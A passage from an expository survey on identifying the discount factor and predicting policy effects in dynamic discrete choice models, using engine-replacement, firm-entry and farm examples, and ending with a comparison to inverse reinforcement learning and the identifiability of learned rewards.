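where $D(\beta)$ is the difference between the two cases in how much future value the choice adds. A person may respond weakly because they care little about a large future gain, or because they care a lot about a small one.

Abbring and Daljord construct a three-state example in which the observed difference is 0.04. The future gain differs by about 0.12 units at β = 0.34 and by about 0.04 units at β = 0.95. Multiplying each difference by its β gives 0.04, so an extremely impatient person and a patient one would make exactly the same choices even though the exclusion restriction is true. They prove that the number of solutions for β is finite, leaving aside values arbitrarily close to 1. According to Hao and colleagues, later work showed that there are never more solutions than states.

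This result corrected a common misreading of Magnac and Thesmar, who had proved that a different exclusion restriction gives a unique β. Their restriction requires the difference in value between two sequences of choices to be the same in two states. One sequence is option $a$ now and the reference option next period, and the other is the reference option in both periods. Both are followed by the best choices from then on. Because this difference includes future payoffs, it is hard to find a reason for it to be equal in two states. Applied researchers nevertheless cited the theorem to support restrictions on current utility alone. Abbring and Daljord give the example of a study of housing demand in which a neighborhood's past amenities help predict its future ones but do not affect how pleasant it is now.

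A second exclusion restriction can rule out false solutions, because the true β must satisfy both. In another constructed example, one restriction allows 0.17 and 0.90 and the other allows 0.07 and 0.90, which leaves only 0.90. But Abbring and Daljord then changed the choice probabilities by amounts too small to show at two decimal places. The solutions became 0.16 and 0.91 for one restriction and 0.25 and 0.68 for the other, with none in common. With an illustrative margin of error, values from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91 came close to satisfying both restrictions. A researcher with these data should report both ranges, because an average of the two would fall among values that the data reject.

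### Terminal actions and last periods

Many models include a permanent choice, such as retirement, or a final period after which no decisions remain. Both make a model easier to solve, but Magnac and Thesmar show that neither is enough to determine β. If a firm can leave a market for good and leaving is worth zero, every value of β still fits the data when paired with its own set of profits from staying.

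A permanent choice becomes informative about the discount factor when the researcher knows or assumes something more. For the firm, knowing the profit from staying in a single state would be enough. Alternatively, the researcher can assume that flow utility is the same in the last two periods. Choices in the last period reveal current utility directly because there is no future to consider. Any change in behavior between the two periods must then come from concern for the future.

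Suppose a market will close after next year, and half of the firms still there next year will choose to operate. Operating and leaving must then be equally profitable on average. If profits are the same this year, a myopic firm (β = 0) will stay with probability 50 percent. The probability is 59 percent at β = 0.5 and 65 percent at β = 0.9, because staying preserves the option to operate next year. Since raising β from 0 to 1 only raises the probability of staying from 50 to 67 percent, small errors in measuring behavior produce large errors in β.

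According to Abbring and Daljord, Yao and colleagues (2012) used this argument to study how customers choose cellphone plans, and Chung and colleagues (2014) used it to study how salespeople respond to their pay schemes. The method usually requires data from the final period, which many panels do not reach. It also requires that preferences not change in the final period. For example, a worker in the last year before compulsory retirement may enjoy the job less than in the previous year for reasons unrelated to the future.

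### Restricting the form of utility

Researchers often estimate β without looking for an exclusion restriction, because they assume a simple utility function. In *Joint Analysis of the Discount Factor and Payoff Parameters*, Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) prove that if utility is linear in a limited number of parameters, choice data generally determine those parameters and β together. They also show that the value of β does not depend on how the researcher normalizes parameters that the data cannot determine. They applied the method to the American cement industry, where firms chose whether to enter a market and at which of five capacity levels to operate, and report estimating β with reasonable precision.

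An estimate obtained this way is only as convincing as the assumed form of utility. Rust's evidence against myopia, for example, disappeared when he allowed the cost function to be nonlinear.

If a researcher uses both an exclusion restriction and a convenient functional form for utility, it may be unclear which of them determined the estimate of the discount factor, β. Abbring and Daljord suggest estimating β from the exclusion restriction first, then estimating utility. A mistake in the form of the utility function then cannot distort the estimate of β.

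Hao and colleagues use weaker assumptions about the shape of utility. In the three-state engine example, a researcher might doubt that new and worn engines cost exactly the same to run but be confident that a worn engine costs no less. If the manager replaces 2.5 percent of new engines, this weaker assumption implies that β is at most 0.91. With a higher β, keeping a worn engine would have to be worth more than keeping a new one.

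Economic theory can supply other restrictions of this kind. Diminishing returns limit the curvature of utility, which again gives a range for β. Some assumptions give equations instead of ranges. If a firm's profit is proportional to the size of its market, minus a fixed cost, then profits at three different market sizes must lie on a straight line. Similarly, if the cost of entering a market is the same in good and bad times, the profits of new and existing firms must differ by a constant. Each equation leaves only a few possible values of β, and sometimes only one.

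In a constructed example with a true β of 0.95, Hao and colleagues found that the inequalities together narrowed β to between 0.939 and 0.972, and that either kind of equation was enough to determine it. Real data would give wider ranges because they have sampling error, which the example does not. The approach can also work without setting any option's utility to zero. In one of their market entry models, the data determine β even though they cannot separate fixed costs, entry costs and the resale value of equipment.

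### When the data can reject a restriction

A model with unrestricted utility can match any choice probabilities, so no data could reject it. A restriction that helps determine the discount factor β also makes it possible for data to reject the model.

In the three-state example, if new and worn engines cost the same to run, the manager must replace between 2.2 and 10 percent of new engines. If he replaced 2 percent, β would have to be 1.05, and if he replaced 12 percent, β would have to be negative. In a large sample, either result would be evidence against the exclusion restriction or another part of the model. Researchers using the nested fixed point algorithm can miss this problem because they usually search only for values of β between 0 and 1. Abbring and Daljord recommend solving the restriction for β directly, since the calculation can return an impossible value.

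Passing this test is weak evidence for the restriction. Suppose keeping a new engine is worth 0.3 units more than keeping a worn one, and the true β is 0.72. The manager will then replace about 2.5 percent of new engines. A researcher who assumes equal utilities will estimate β at 0.91 and get a perfect fit. As Abbring and Daljord point out, the researcher cannot detect such a mistake from the data, and so has to defend the restriction on other grounds.

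Several restrictions provide a stronger test because a single β must satisfy all of them. A utility function with few parameters also provides a stronger test, which is why Rust could compare his cost functions with an unrestricted benchmark. Shape restrictions are testable too, since there may be no β at which utility has the required shape. A single inequality is a weaker test because it may hold at every β. It does in the two-state example, where keeping a new engine is worth 2.197 units more than keeping an old one whatever the value of β.

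Researchers can test whether a choice is permanent, for example by checking whether retired people return to work, but confirming that it is does not help to determine β. Without further restrictions, they cannot use choices to test the assumption that the reference option has a utility of zero, because any other known values would fit equally well.

### The values researchers use

Hao and colleagues report that most studies fix β between 0.9 and 0.99, while those that estimate it often find lower values. Their examples include the study of cellphone plans, the study of salespeople and one by De Groote and Verboven (2019) on households' adoption of green technology. De Groote and Verboven compare how households respond to costs and benefits that arrive at different times, using regulations that change future expenses but not current ones.

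In their own application, Hao and colleagues study crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Planting corn on a field affects what will grow well there the next year, so choosing a crop involves a trade-off between current and future profit. Because farmers rotate their crops to different degrees, Hao and colleagues divide the fields into unobserved types, each with its own utility function and β. In one type, the partial rotators, corn is followed by corn about 40 percent of the time. For these fields, the assumption that a crop's payoff does not fall when market conditions make it more profitable implies a β between 0.681 and 0.848.

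Such a farmer would value a dollar of next year's profit at 68 to 85 cents today. This range is entirely below the values that researchers usually assume, but it applies to one type of field in one county and does not include sampling error. A low β may also reflect something other than impatience, such as the risk of losing a rented field next year or being able to borrow only at a high interest rate.

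Other estimates vary widely. The retirement models gave values of β from about 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the assumed shocks, and the re-estimated model of young men's careers gave about 0.94, which is within the usual range. These estimates suggest that β depends on the people, the decision and the rest of the model, so the low ones do not justify replacing 0.95 with another standard value.

The length of a period also matters when comparing these numbers, because a β that looks conventional can imply a great deal of impatience if the period is short. A β of 0.99 means a yearly discount factor of 0.89 if people decide every month, but only 0.59 if they decide every week. In Keane and Wolpin's welfare model, β is 0.93 for a six-month period, or about 0.86 a year.

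### Trying several values

Researchers who fix β can check whether their conclusions depend on it by re-estimating the model at other values. Hao and colleagues cite Fowlie and colleagues (2016) and Igami (2017), who did this, and Lau (2024), who provides a general method. The check is most useful when it covers every value the evidence allows. If an exclusion restriction leaves two separate ranges of β, for example, researchers can calculate utilities and predictions for each value in both.

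A researcher who tried only conventional values of the discount factor β would conclude that the choice hardly matters, and could miss large effects on policy predictions. In the two-state engine example, raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the estimated utility of keeping an old engine by only 10 percent, from 1.448 to 1.593. But lowering β to 0.68, the bottom of the range for the Iowa fields, would reduce the estimate to 1.094.

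### Present bias

All these methods assume that people discount at a constant rate. Many people seem instead to give extra weight to the present. Abbring and Daljord cite a 2002 review by Frederick and colleagues, which found that data often reject constant discounting in favor of present bias. The standard model of present bias, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds a factor $\kappa$ that reduces the weight on everything after the current period:

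$$u_t+\kappa\left(\beta u_{t+1}+\beta^2u_{t+2}+\beta^3u_{t+3}+\cdots\right)$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, this is ordinary discounting. Suppose instead that $\kappa$ is 0.7 and β is 0.95, with one period a year. Next year has a weight of 0.665 relative to this year, but the year after next has a weight of 0.95 relative to next year. A person with these preferences would rather have $100 now than $140 in a year, but would rather have $140 in two years than $100 in one. Once the first year has passed, they will want to switch to the $100.

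Present bias can make an estimate of the long-run discount factor β misleadingly low. In the next-to-last period, only one future period remains, so choices depend on β and the present-bias factor $\kappa$ only through their product. If β is 0.95 and $\kappa$ is 0.7, a researcher who compares the last two periods and assumes constant discounting would estimate β at 0.665. Earlier choices can help separate β from $\kappa$, because they also depend on how the person weighs one future period against another.

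The researcher must also decide whether people anticipate their own present bias. A sophisticated person knows they will be present-biased later and plans accordingly, while a naive person expects to be patient. A partially naive person expects some present bias, but less than they will have.

With two unknown discount factors, the researcher needs at least two exclusion restrictions. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that a variable affecting the future but not current utility typically supplies more than two. They find that such restrictions usually determine both factors in principle, but precise estimates are hard to obtain. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives conditions under which choices determine both factors for sophisticated people in problems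 with a known end date.

Economists still disagree about some of these results. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* credits Fang and Wang (2015) with the first study of whether choices can determine the parameters of a dynamic discrete choice model with present bias. Fang and Wang allowed for partial naivety and applied their model to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord argue that Fang and Wang's main theorem has no implications for whether the data can determine these parameters, or even whether they can determine β in a model without present bias.

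A person may delay a task because of present bias, but a patient person may also delay it because today is a bad day for it. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) studies people who decide when to complete a task whose payoff varies randomly from day to day. In the case it considers, the timing of their choices can reveal present bias only if the researcher assumes a particular form for the distribution of payoffs, including features beyond its basic shape, and such an assumption seldom has a convincing economic justification. Other researchers have used students' willingness to set themselves early deadlines as evidence that they know they procrastinate. But if the payoffs on different days are independent and come from the same distribution, even a person with present bias would never pay for an earlier deadline, because it would take away the chance to wait for a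 better day.

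## When models that fit equally well predict different responses

Models that fit the same choices perfectly may predict the same response to one new policy and different responses to another. In the two-state engine example, the myopic model (β = 0) and the patient model (β = 0.9) both predict that the manager keeps 90 percent of new engines and 50 percent of old ones. Suppose better maintenance means that a new engine stays new if the manager keeps it. Keeping and replacing a new engine then lead to the same future, so only the current utility of keeping it matters. That utility is 2.197 in the myopic model and 3.646 in the patient one. The myopic model therefore still predicts that the manager will keep 90 percent of new engines, while the patient model predicts 97.5 percent.

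Better maintenance removes the patient manager's reason for replacing new engines, which was to avoid having an old one next period. The myopic manager never considered the next period, so his behavior doesn't change. The myopic model predicts 10 replacements per 100 new engines and the patient model predicts 2.5, a fourfold difference that matters to anyone buying engines.

### The same β with a different normalization

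Models with the same β can also predict different responses. Both models above set the utility of replacing to zero in both states. Suppose instead that β is 0.9 and that a new engine sells for 1 unit more than an old one when the manager removes it. Keeping an engine then means a loss worth 0.9 units today, because the company will have an old engine to sell next period instead of a new one. The manager's choices are the same as before, so his current gain from keeping an engine rather than replacing it must be 0.9 units larger than the first normalization implied.

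The table gives the percentage of engines kept under each model, first under current conditions and then after two different changes.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.9, equal resale values | β = 0.9, new engines sell for 1 unit more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current conditions: new engines | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Current conditions: old engines | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Replacing costs 1 unit more: new engines | 96.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
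| Replacing costs 1 unit more: old engines | 73.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| Kept new engines stay new: new engines | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.9 |
| Kept new engines stay new: old engines | 50.0 | 15.4 | 7.0 |

The two patient models predict exactly the same response to a higher replacement cost, because resale values affect the manager's decision in the same way before and after the increase. They predict different responses to better maintenance, which stops a kept engine from losing its resale value. The myopic model's predictions differ from theirs in both cases. A prediction can therefore be unaffected by a mistaken normalization and still depend on β.

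### When the normalization does not matter

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give a general condition for the case where β and the shock distribution are known. Suppose a researcher adds an amount to the utility of the reference option $r$ in each state, and let $\delta$ be the list of these amounts. Choices stay the same if the researcher also adds $A_a\delta$ to the utility of every other option $a$, where $A_a=(I-\beta F_a)(I-\beta F_r)^{-1}$. In the resale example, these compensating amounts made keeping 0.9 units more attractive relative to replacing.

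A policy may alter utilities, transitions or both. Suppose it turns each option's utility $u_a$ into $H_au_a+g_a$, where the matrix $H_a$ rescales utilities or moves them between states and $g_a$ adds known amounts. If $\tilde A_a$ is the new value of $A_a$, the predicted choices do not depend on the normalization if, and only if, for every option $a$ other than $r$,

$$H_aA_a=\tilde A_aH_r$$

The condition requires that the amounts that offset a change of normalization before the policy must still offset it afterward. The known additions $g_a$ do not appear in the condition, so they cannot make it fail. Researchers can check it without estimating any utilities, since it involves only β, the transition probabilities and the policy. In a model with unobserved types, they have to check it for each type.

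A higher replacement cost satisfies the condition because it changes neither the transitions nor the scale of any utility. Better maintenance violates it because $\tilde A_a$ differs from $A_a$.

### Which policies are safe

According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, Aguirregabiria showed in 2010 that predictions about known additions to utility do not depend on the normalization in models with two options and a final period. In *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, Norets and Tang (2014) proved the same for problems with no final period, and for policies that multiply all utilities by the same known number. Kalouptsidi and colleagues then showed that these are essentially the only changes to utility for which predictions do not depend on the normalization, whatever the transitions. A fixed tuition subsidy is one such change if the researcher knows how much utility a dollar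 provides.

Models that fit equally well usually predict different responses to a percentage change in the payoff of one option. For example, if the researcher has set the utility of replacing an engine to zero, raising the replacement cost by 10 percent changes nothing in the model. Rust's calculations of how many engines Zurcher would buy at different prices can have the same problem. Suppose higher wages for mechanics raise replacement costs by the same percentage at every mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the prediction then depends on Rust's assumptions that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a fresh engine has no operating cost.

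Predicted responses to changes in transitions are also generally unreliable. Norets and Tang found that setting the reference option's utility to zero usually gives wrong predictions unless its true utility is the same in every state. If the true utility is 5 everywhere, replacing it with zero doesn't affect these predictions. The errors come from ignoring differences between states, such as the resale value of a newer engine. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) reached a similar conclusion about firms that enter and leave markets, and gave an example in which the normalization reversed the direction of the predicted response.

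Models that restrict the form of utility are an important exception. Suppose a firm's profit depends on demand in a way the researcher can estimate, and the firm cannot influence demand. The researcher can then predict how the firm would respond to more volatile demand, even if the data cannot separate its entry cost from its other costs. Many published studies of changed transitions are of this kind, but their predictions still depend on having the right form for profit.

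Models that fit equally well predict the same response to removing an option if the transitions for the remaining options stay the same. The condition for adding an option is stricter, because the new option's utility and transitions must be weighted averages of those of existing options. A new welfare benefit fails this condition if claiming it involves a stigma that no existing option has. The models also predict the same response to giving one group another group's utilities if the researcher replaces the utilities of every option and both groups have the same transitions. Their predictions can differ if the researcher replaces only one option's utility, for instance by giving firms in one market the entry costs of another.

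When firms compete, models that fit equally well can predict different responses even to a known addition to payoffs, such as a subsidy. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that rivals' behavior affects a firm's best decision in much the same way as transition probabilities do. A subsidy changes how rivals behave, so for each firm it also acts like a change in those probabilities.

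### A subsidy for entering a market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firm that decides each period whether to operate. The firm pays 9 units to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each later period of operation, and it receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. The discount factor is 0.95. Researchers cannot separate these three amounts using choice data, so they usually set the fixed cost or the scrap value to zero.

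Setting the scrap value to zero makes entering less attractive, because the firm no longer expects to receive 10 units when it leaves. The estimated entry cost must then fall by 0.95 × 10, to −0.5, to match how often firms enter. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead makes entering more attractive, because the firm gains 5.5 units in every period, worth 110 in total. The scrap value must then rise to 120 to explain why firms ever leave, and the entry cost must rise to 113.5.

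A subsidy of 0.9 units and a 10 percent cut in entry costs are the same policy in the true model. The table gives their effects when demand is low, with the percentage cut in the last three rows. "Firm value" means the change in the expected discounted value of a firm outside the market.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Entry before the policy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
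| Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Estimated entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Entry with a 10% cut | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in firm value with a 10% cut | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

All three models predict the same response to the fixed subsidy. For the percentage cut, the model without a scrap value predicts that entry will fall. Its entry cost is negative, so a 10 percent cut moves the cost closer to zero and acts as a tax on entry instead of a subsidy. A researcher would probably notice a negative entry cost, but would be less likely to question a cost of 113.5 without records to compare it with.

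The same thing happened with real data on American farmland. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated a model of whether farmers plant crops, first assuming that switching to other land uses never has a cost or benefit of its own, then replacing that assumption with land resale prices. Both versions predict that a lasting 10 percent rise in crop returns would increase cropland by about 5.7 percent. But for a policy resembling a fertilizer tax, which raises the cost of replanting crops without leaving the land fallow, the first version predicts 32 percent more cropland and the second predicts 16 percent less.

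The first version gives an implausible answer because it estimates that planting costs about $2,600 an acre after a year without crops, compared with $700 after a year with them. In the version with resale prices, the estimates are about $1,100 and $1,200, so planting is slightly cheaper on fallow land. But the confidence intervals for those costs overlap widely, and the method assumes that resale prices measure what land is worth to its owner. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the normalization matters than that cropland would fall by 16 percent.

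### Predicting welfare

Predicting how much people gain from a policy can require more information than predicting their choices. Suppose a researcher adds 5 units to every utility in every state. The model still predicts the same choices, both before and after a policy that raises all utilities by 10 percent. But the predicted gain from the policy is 0.5 units larger in every period, or 5 units in total when β is 0.9.

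Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the predicted choices do not depend on the normalization, and the policy leaves at least one option's utility and transitions unchanged, then the change in welfare does not depend on the normalization either. The same is true when the policy adds a known amount to utility, which is why all three models of the firm give the same gain from the fixed subsidy.

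Even then, the percentage gain may be meaningless. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, compares it to a percentage change in temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 percent in Celsius but 3.6 percent in kelvins, because the two scales have different zero points. Welfare in these models has no natural zero, so its percentage change also depends on where the zero is set. Gao recommends that researchers state which models their assumptions treat as equivalent and check whether each reported prediction is the same in all of them.

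### What a holdout sample must change

These results imply that a holdout sample is informative about a counterfactual only if it involves a change in the features on which equally well-fitting models disagree. If the manager in the engine example faced a higher replacement cost, his choices would provide evidence about β but not about resale values, since both patient models predict the same response. Passing that test would not show that either model could predict the effect of better maintenance.

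The strength of the evidence also depends on how far apart the predictions are. If replacement costs 1 unit more, the myopic model predicts that the manager will keep 73.1 percent of old engines, and the patient model with equal resale values predicts 68.3 percent. It would take about 360 decisions for that gap to be twice its standard error. Under better maintenance, the predictions are 50.0 and 15.4 percent, and about ten decisions would be enough. The shares of new and old engines kept under better maintenance would together determine β and the difference in resale values, provided β is above zero and the manager's preferences stay the same.

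Norets and Tang prove a related result for two groups that have the same utilities but different transitions. If β and the shock distribution are known and the transitions differ enough, the groups' choices determine all the utilities, apart from a constant. Norets and Tang suggest comparing workers who have private pensions with those who have public ones, because their retirement incomes evolve differently. The comparison would mislead if people who value leisure more tend to choose jobs with one kind of pension.

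The same reasoning applies to Keane and Wolpin's Texas holdout sample, where benefits were lower but claiming them did not use up a limited entitlement. Good predictions for Texas would be little evidence that a model can predict responses to a time limit on welfare, under which each month of benefits a woman claims today reduces what she can claim later.

### Reporting a range

When no suitable holdout exists, researchers can report the range of predictions from all models that fit. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, search for the lowest and highest values of a chosen outcome, such as average entry or welfare. The search covers all utilities that reproduce the observed choices and satisfy any restrictions the researcher is willing to defend. For each set of utilities, the predicted choices must be optimal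 under the new policy. If the outcome varies continuously with the utilities and choices, every value between the lowest and highest is also possible.

The firm example shows how restrictions narrow the range of predictions. Suppose the researcher assumes only that the entry cost, fixed cost and scrap value do not vary with demand and are not negative. The entry cost can then be anything from 0 to 113.5. With a 10 percent cut in that cost, predicted entry when demand is low ranges from 73.0 to 99.8 percent. This range is too wide to determine how large the effect would be, but it rules out a fall in entry. If records showed that the entry cost is at most 9 units, the top of the range would drop to 80.3 percent.

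Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues used this method to re-examine a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout of three subsidies for exporters. The original study found that subsidizing export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidizing the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, but only if the amount a firm recovers when it stops exporting does not vary with its circumstances. If that amount can vary, subsidizing the cost of starting to export might be the best option. A government choosing between the subsidies would therefore benefit more from data on what firms recover than from more records of the same export decisions.

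A finite sample makes the ends of the range uncertain, and Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues provide confidence sets that account for this. They also extend the method to cases where β and the shock distribution are unknown.

*Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) points out that uncertainty about the shock distribution can affect a prediction twice, because researchers use the distribution both to estimate utilities and to solve the model under the new policy. The two effects may partly cancel. Norets and Tang generated choices from a version of Rust's bus model and then dropped the assumption of extreme value shocks. Parameters up to five times their true values could fit the choices, and without the assumption of linear costs, some utilities could be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. Yet for most mileages, the predicted replacement probabilities under new conditions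 stayed within a narrow range.

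## What this implies for inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward is easy to write down for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but much harder for cleaning a table or driving considerately. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the behavior of an expert, who may be a person or another program. Ng and Russell introduced the problem in 2000, thirteen years after Rust's study of bus engines. A survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two fields and finds that they share much of their mathematics and the same identification problem.

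### One model, two vocabularies

Most terms in one field have a counterpart in the other.

| Dynamic discrete choice | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Flow utility | Reward |
| Choice probabilities | The expert's policy |
| Value of an option, including the future | Soft Q-value |
| Spread of the taste shocks | Temperature, or weight on entropy |
| Estimating choice probabilities without a utility function | Behavioral cloning |
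| Counterfactual with new transition probabilities | Reward transfer |

The fields explain random behavior differently. Economists assume that people always pick the best option, but that the researcher cannot see all their reasons. In maximum causal entropy, a leading approach to inverse reinforcement learning, the expert has a direct preference for varied behavior. Entropy measures that variety. It is zero if the expert always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. In each state, the expert chooses the probabilities $q(a)$ that maximize

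$$\sum_a q(a)\,v(a,x)-\sigma\sum_a q(a)\log q(a)$$

where $v(a,x)$ is the value of an action and $\sigma$ is the temperature. The solution is

$$P(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{v(a,x)/\sigma}}{\sum_j e^{v(j,x)/\sigma}}$$

Economists call this formula the logit, and machine-learning researchers call it the softmax. When the temperature is near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, all actions are about equally likely. If two actions are equally good and $\sigma$ is 1, the preference for variety adds log 2, or 0.69 units, to the value of the state. In an economist's model, the same 0.69 units are the average gain from being able to pick the option with the better taste shock.

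Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that the dynamic discrete choice model and the entropy-regularized model coincide when the shocks are independent, mean-zero extreme value draws with a scale of 1 and the weight on entropy is 1. Given the same reward and discount factor, the two models then assign the same probability to any particular sequence of states and actions. A record of behavior, however long, therefore could not be used to tell whether an expert has hidden tastes or likes variety.

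The models diverge if the economist uses normal or persistent shocks, or adds unobserved types. Some inverse reinforcement learning methods also depart from the shared model. Rawat and Rust note that Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, uses the logit formula but calculates future rewards as if the expert will always take the best action from then on. In that model, the randomness in the expert's choices is a mistake that the expert does not anticipate.

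### Differences in practice

Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a policy and whether it will benefit them. Engineers often want a machine that can do what an expert does, and they work on a much larger scale. Rust's model had 90 states and a handful of parameters. According to Rawat and Rust, Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred the preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

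The fields also treat transition probabilities differently. An economist usually estimates them before estimating utility. An engineer may already know them from a road map or a simulator, or may use a model-free method, which learns from the observed transitions without estimating their probabilities. Model-free methods help when these probabilities are hard to assign, such as the probability of a novel's next chapter given the text so far. But a researcher who wants to predict behavior under new transitions still has to specify them.

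Recent methods combine the two traditions. The method in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) uses neural networks and needs no model of the transitions, but it still requires a known reward for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of readers of serialized fiction in which Lee and colleagues (2026) set the reward for quitting to zero. Both assumptions are versions of the economist's normalization, and a wrong one can cause the same errors in predictions.

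### What demonstrations reveal about a reward

Researchers have long hoped that a learned reward would be more useful than a copy of the expert's behavior. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. A robot that copies someone's walk may fall on ice, but a robot that has learned where the person wants to go can find another way to get there. This argument holds if the learned reward is correct, but demonstrations alone may not be enough to determine the correct reward.

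Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that is consistent with a given policy. If the temperature, discount factor and transitions are known, each such reward has the form

$$r(a,x)=\sigma\log P(a\mid x)+V(x)-\beta\sum_{x'}f(x'\mid x,a)\,V(x')$$

where $V$ can be any list of values for the states. This leaves one undetermined number for each state, which economists usually remove with a normalization.

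Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\sigma\log P(a\mid x)$. An agent that maximizes this reward will imitate the expert perfectly, but only because the reward encodes the expert's policy. Every state has the same value under this reward, so the agent would behave the same way under any transitions and any discount factor, as behavioral cloning also predicts.

Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations from two experts can determine the reward up to an additive constant if the experts share a reward but have different known discount factors or face sufficiently different transitions. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behavior, so the constant can't be determined without observing rewards directly.

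Another solution is to assume that the reward depends on the state but not on the action, though this can also fail. Suppose a worker's states alternate between day and night whatever the worker does. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward in every day state and subtracting 1.11 in every night state changes no decisions, because each gain cancels the discounted loss that follows it. The assumption also doesn't suit many economic problems, in which actions such as replacing an engine have their own costs.

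### Held-out demonstrations from the same environment

As with the economists' models, testing a learned reward on held-out data from the same environment can reveal overfitting, but it cannot identify the expert's reward among the rewards that predict the same behavior there.

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Rawat and Rust report that the model correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in a holdout sample. That is good evidence that it could predict routes on those streets. But replacing its reward with the logarithm of its own choice probabilities would not have changed any of its predictions.

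Restricting the reward to a few features of each road makes the score more informative about drivers' motives, because it rules out most of the equivalent rewards. The conclusion then depends on having the right features, much as Rust's evidence against myopia depended on a linear cost function. A poor score would be evidence against the chosen features, but the wrong features could still score well on familiar streets.

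### Matching averages with the wrong transitions

Maximum causal entropy methods choose the reward so that the model's average discounted totals of certain features, such as miles driven on highways, match the expert's. A close match on those features therefore doesn't test the model. Similarly, matching the total for each option doesn't test a logit model with a constant for every option, because such a model always matches those totals. These methods also use the assumed transitions to calculate the model's averages, so the match can hide errors in the transitions.

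Suppose a taxi driver decides each hour whether to go to the airport. A trip earns a fare worth 4 units if demand there is high in the next hour, and nothing otherwise. For simplicity, the driver gives the next hour as much weight as this one. Demand is high half the time and has a 90 percent chance of staying the same from one hour to the next. A researcher knows the value of the fare and wants to infer the cost of the trip, but wrongly assumes that demand in each hour is independent of demand in the hour before.

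| | True model | Wrong transitions, one cost | Wrong transitions, cost varies with demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cost of a trip when demand is high | 3.19 | 2.71 | 1.59 |
| Cost of a trip when demand is low | 3.19 | 2.71 | 4.79 |
| Trips when demand is high | 60% | 33% | 60% |
| Trips when demand is low | 6% | 33% | 6% |
| Average over all hours | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Trips if every trip earned a fare: demand high | 69% | 78% | 92% |
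| Trips if every trip earned a fare: demand low | 69% | 78% | 31% |

All three models match the average number of trips. Comparing choices at each level of demand shows that the model with one cost fits poorly, but the more flexible model matches those choices too. It fits the driver's caution in quiet hours with a high cost of driving, but the driver is actually cautious because one quiet hour is usually followed by another. If the airport guaranteed a fare for every trip, the flexible model would make the worst predictions of the three, even though it fits better than the model with one cost.

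The researcher could find the error by checking what happened after each trip. About 83 percent of the driver's trips earn a fare, while both wrong models imply 50 percent. As with the tables of two-year histories, the error shows up in consecutive periods but not in the averages.

That check compares the assumed transitions with the real ones, but the driver's choices depend on the driver's beliefs about them. If the driver also thinks that demand is independent from hour to hour, correcting the transitions would make the inferred cost less accurate. Rawat and Rust warn that model-free methods have the same problem, because they too assume that the expert's expectations are right. They cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could treat the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game, and so infer the players' beliefs from their serves.

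*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for the standard models, a tiny error in the transition probabilities can lead to a reward that favors the wrong actions. In the paper, rewards can depend on an action's outcome. Suppose the model assumes that an action has two equally likely outcomes. A reward of zero after both has the same average as a reward of 100 after one and −100 after the other, so both fit the expert's choices equally well. But if the first outcome's probability is really 51 percent, the second reward makes the action worth 2 units on average, or 200 if the rewards are 10,000 and −10,000.

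This is a worst case, and few researchers would consider such extreme rewards. Limiting the size of the reward also limits the damage from a small error. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a condition under which a reward learned from one expert will work after a small change in transitions, provided the researcher limits the possible rewards in advance.

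### A discount factor set by convention

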